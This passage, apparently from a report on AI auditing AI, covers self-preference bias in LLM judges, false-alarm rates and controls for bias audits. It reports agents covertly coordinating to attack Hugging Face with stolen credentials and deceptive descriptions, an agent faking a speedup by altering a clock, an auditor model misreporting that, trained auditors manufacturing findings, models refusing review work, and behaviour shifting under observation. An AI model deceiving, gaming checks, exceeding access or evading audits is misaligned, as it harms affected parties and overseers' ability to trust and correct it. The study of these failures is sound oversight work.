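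The preference can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers from four families of open models, using one judge from each family. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference (points) |
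|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The average difference is 6.7 points. A judge that chose at random would give every family 50%, so Yi's result could come from a poor judge rather than a biased one. That explanation doesn't work for Gemma, whose judge gave it more than 50% although the other judges gave it less.

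The order of the answers had a larger effect than the model family. When the researchers swapped the answers, the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. An auditor that compares two answers should therefore judge them in both orders. Awuni and colleagues did this and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which cancels a preference for the first position but also discards information.

### How much of the preference is real

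Researchers disagree about how to measure self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a high win rate for a judge's own answers could reflect either bias or quality. The simplest measure compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this measure gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, but it mostly tracks the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a "gold" score, which stands for an answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer.

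Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even measures of self-preference that account for answer quality can count a judge's confusion as bias. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it may vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. The researchers therefore measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

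On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points remained after the correction for uncertainty. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. In the paper's reproductions of four earlier studies, half of the results lost statistical significance. According to the introduction, uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, but the abstract applies that figure to the results that stayed significant, so the overall share is unclear.

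In the Qwen models, the remaining preference tended to grow with size. It was about zero or slightly negative in the three smallest models, 4.9 points at 7 billion weights, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. If this continues in larger models, the problem could be worse in the models people are most likely to choose as auditors. However, results from one model family on one dataset are weak evidence of a trend.

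Other results are small or mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored descriptions of a model's internal workings.

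*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several possible causes of self-preference, including recognition of the model's own writing and a preference for text that the judge finds predictable. Awuni and colleagues found some support for predictability as a cause. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This is a correlation, and a judge may find an answer predictable because it shares the beliefs behind it, which would make self-preference hard to distinguish from shared error.

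The problem matters for audits because companies often use their own models to check new ones. Anthropic, for example, uses existing Claude models to help assess the alignment of later ones. A lenient auditor can still reveal a bias. If it overlooks half of the target's errors in every group, true error rates of 10% and 30% will appear as 5% and 15%. The gap shrinks, but one rate is still three times the other. Leniency is more misleading when a buyer compares two models, because an auditor related to one model could make it look less biased than the other.

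Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of such a panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of pairwise comparisons, relative to a panel that represented the families equally. The study of circuit explainers kept the lower of its two judges' scores, so neither judge could inflate a result alone. An audit could similarly count a fault if either auditor reports one, but it would then include both auditors' false alarms.

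### False alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested whether models could find reward hacking and sandbagging in the logs of AI agents. Reward hacking is cheating to get a good score on a task, and sandbagging is deliberately doing worse than one could. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best of them caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

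The logs came from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. People had reviewed 2,690 of them, including 1,014 that showed no misconduct. In METR's own test, also at a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors had caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, so the newer models improved mainly on reward hacking. METR staged the sandbagging by telling a model to underperform and then editing those instructions out of its recorded reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that sandbags without being told to.

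A 5% false-positive rate sounds low, but it produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are faulty and the auditor catches 80% of faults. It will correctly flag 80 of the 100 faulty cases and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, will be right. If *π* is the share of faulty cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

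*rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

With the same auditor, the results for other shares of faulty cases are:

| Share of cases that are faulty | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 94.1% |

When 1% of cases are faulty, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right. An auditor can usually lower the rate by requiring a higher score before it flags a case, but it then misses more faults. METR's auditors scored each log from 0 to 10 but rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so raising the required score probably wouldn't change their rate much.

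A second auditor could check the flags. If it had the same recall and false-positive rate but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 64 of the faulty cases and about 25 of the sound ones, so 72% of the confirmed flags would be right. If it instead repeated 60% of the first auditor's false alarms, 297 of them would remain, and only 21% of the confirmed flags would be right even if it confirmed all 80 faulty cases.

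Hall and Thompson conclude that the models are unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Such an estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If *F* is the share of cases flagged, the share that are faulty is

*π* = (*F* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, *F* is 5.75%, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. But when faults are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 6% and the auditor assumed 5%, it would estimate that 2.3% of cases were faulty, more than twice the true share. If 20% of cases were faulty, the same mistake would only raise the estimate to about 21%. Even with METR's 1,014 sound logs, a measured false-positive rate of 5% would have an uncertainty of about 1.3 percentage points in either direction.

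An auditor can also fail by giving no verdict, as when Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Audits should report refusals separately, because counting them as "no fault found" would make the target look better.

Training an auditor can make false alarms more common. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours. They first tried two simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one for identifying the hidden behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two audits of the same target, but keeping false positives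 low also required training on targets with nothing to find. These targets made up half of the training in the best version.

These findings come from tests on misconduct in agent logs, so applying them to bias audits is an inference. The same arithmetic applies, though, if the "cases" are attributes or slices and most of them have no effect. Bias audits have a further problem if the auditor's false-positive rate differs between groups. An auditor that wrongly marks 5% of good answers to one group and 8% to another as errors will report a three-point gap even if the target treats both groups equally.

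### Adopting the target's point of view

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 logs and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all of this themselves, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis.

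According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

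A log is mostly the agent's own account of what it is doing and why, so an auditor that summarises it can easily repeat the agent's justification. The incident doesn't show how often this happens, because METR did not count the cases or compare GPT-5.6 Sol with another model. Self-preference could also explain the failure, because the auditor was reviewing its own company's models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the auditor.

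The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The investigators did not notice either error for some time. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of this. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

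This evidence is also about misconduct rather than bias, but a similar failure seems likely when an auditor reads a target's explanations for its decisions. In the janitor's loan application, the model judged the same income in opposite ways, and each explanation sounds reasonable alone. An auditor would find the problem by comparing the two decisions, but might accept either explanation if it read only that one.

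### Statistical tests in place of verdicts

An audit can limit these problems by letting the model propose a bias but using a fixed statistical test to decide whether it exists. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline used McNemar's test for this. The test's calculation isn't affected by any relationship between the auditor and the target, or by how the target explains its behaviour. The rate of false alarms due to chance is also known in advance, provided that the audit corrects for the number of attributes tested.

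That guarantee covers only errors due to chance. If the model that rewrites résumés also makes them more impressive, the test will correctly detect a shift, but the audit will attribute it to the wrong cause. The pipeline also used a model to check the target's reasoning, and that model's mistakes caused all six of the pipeline's misses on planted biases.

The method works best when the target gives a simple answer, such as "approve" or "reject". If the target writes medical advice or a job reference, a person or a model has to score the text before a test can compare the results. A model should score each text separately without seeing the person's group, and the audit should remove clues such as names where it can. This prevents the auditor from applying different standards to labelled groups, although the content may still reveal the group.

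No test can correct for a target that behaves differently during an audit. A company may switch models, or the target itself may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Test inputs should therefore look as much like ordinary use as possible.

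### Human checks and planted controls

Human checks can show how many of an auditor's flags are right. In the example with 575 flags, checking a random 200 would give the share that are right to within about five percentage points. Faults the auditor missed are much harder to find. Only 20 of the 9,425 cases it did not flag are faulty, so a person who checked 500 unflagged cases at random would expect to find one fault and have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

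A random sample from each group is more useful in a bias audit. In the invented example of shared errors, the auditor reported error rates of 8% and 10% when the true rates were 10% and 30%. If people checked 200 of the target's answers chosen at random from each group, including ones the auditor had passed, they would expect to find about 20 errors in one group and 60 in the other. That would reveal the bias even though the auditor had missed most of it.

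The sample has to be random, and people have to see the original records, because a summary that leaves out important facts can still look consistent with the few lines it quotes. METR's investigators mostly checked excerpts that their analysis agents had selected. The excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Human labels are not perfect either. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers. They dropped one of the three under quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs. An audit should have at least two people label some of the same cases, because an auditor can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that reviewing random interactions doesn't help people anticipate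 new problems. A random sample measures how common a fault is in present use, but it may miss rare or future faults.

Planted controls, which are cases with known faults, help measure what the auditor misses. If the auditor finds 80 of 100 such cases, its recall on faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Sound controls, which are cases known to have no faults, measure false alarms. An auditor would need to review about 300 of them without flagging any to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

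A paired audit could include both sound and faulty controls. The sound controls could be identical applications submitted twice, or pairs that differ only in a detail that should have no effect, such as an arbitrary reference number. The faulty ones could use copies of the target model instructed to favour a group slightly. The auditor should not know which cases are controls. The planted biases should be as small as those that matter in practice, because an auditor that catches blatant bias may still miss a shift of three percentage points.

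Controls can still be easier to detect than real faults, as METR warns about its staged sandbagging. The auditors also missed some obvious real cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock to make the program appear to run a thousand times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the log 0 out of 10 for reward hacking and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. People found such cases by other methods, including searches for unusual scores. It makes sense to keep some of these simpler checks alongside an AI auditor because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

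### The case for AI auditors

Despite its warnings, METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing. Without AI, they could have read a small sample of the logs carefully but would have struggled to follow projects involving hundreds of agents over several days.

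Bias audits have a similar problem of scale. Testing 84 attributes on 200 loan applications requires writing 33,600 versions, before the audit reaches its larger samples. A language model can write them cheaply, and people can check a sample for changes to anything other than the attribute being tested.

AI auditors can also suggest attributes that people did not list, such as the formality of the writing in a loan application. Asking both people and models for attributes should produce a longer list than asking either alone.

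People also misinterpret results, as Johnson and colleagues' experiment with slices showed, so a person's hypothesis needs testing on new cases as much as a model's does. With such a test, a model's bad guess wastes only a few queries. It is therefore much safer to have an unreliable auditor propose attributes than decide whether a bias exists.
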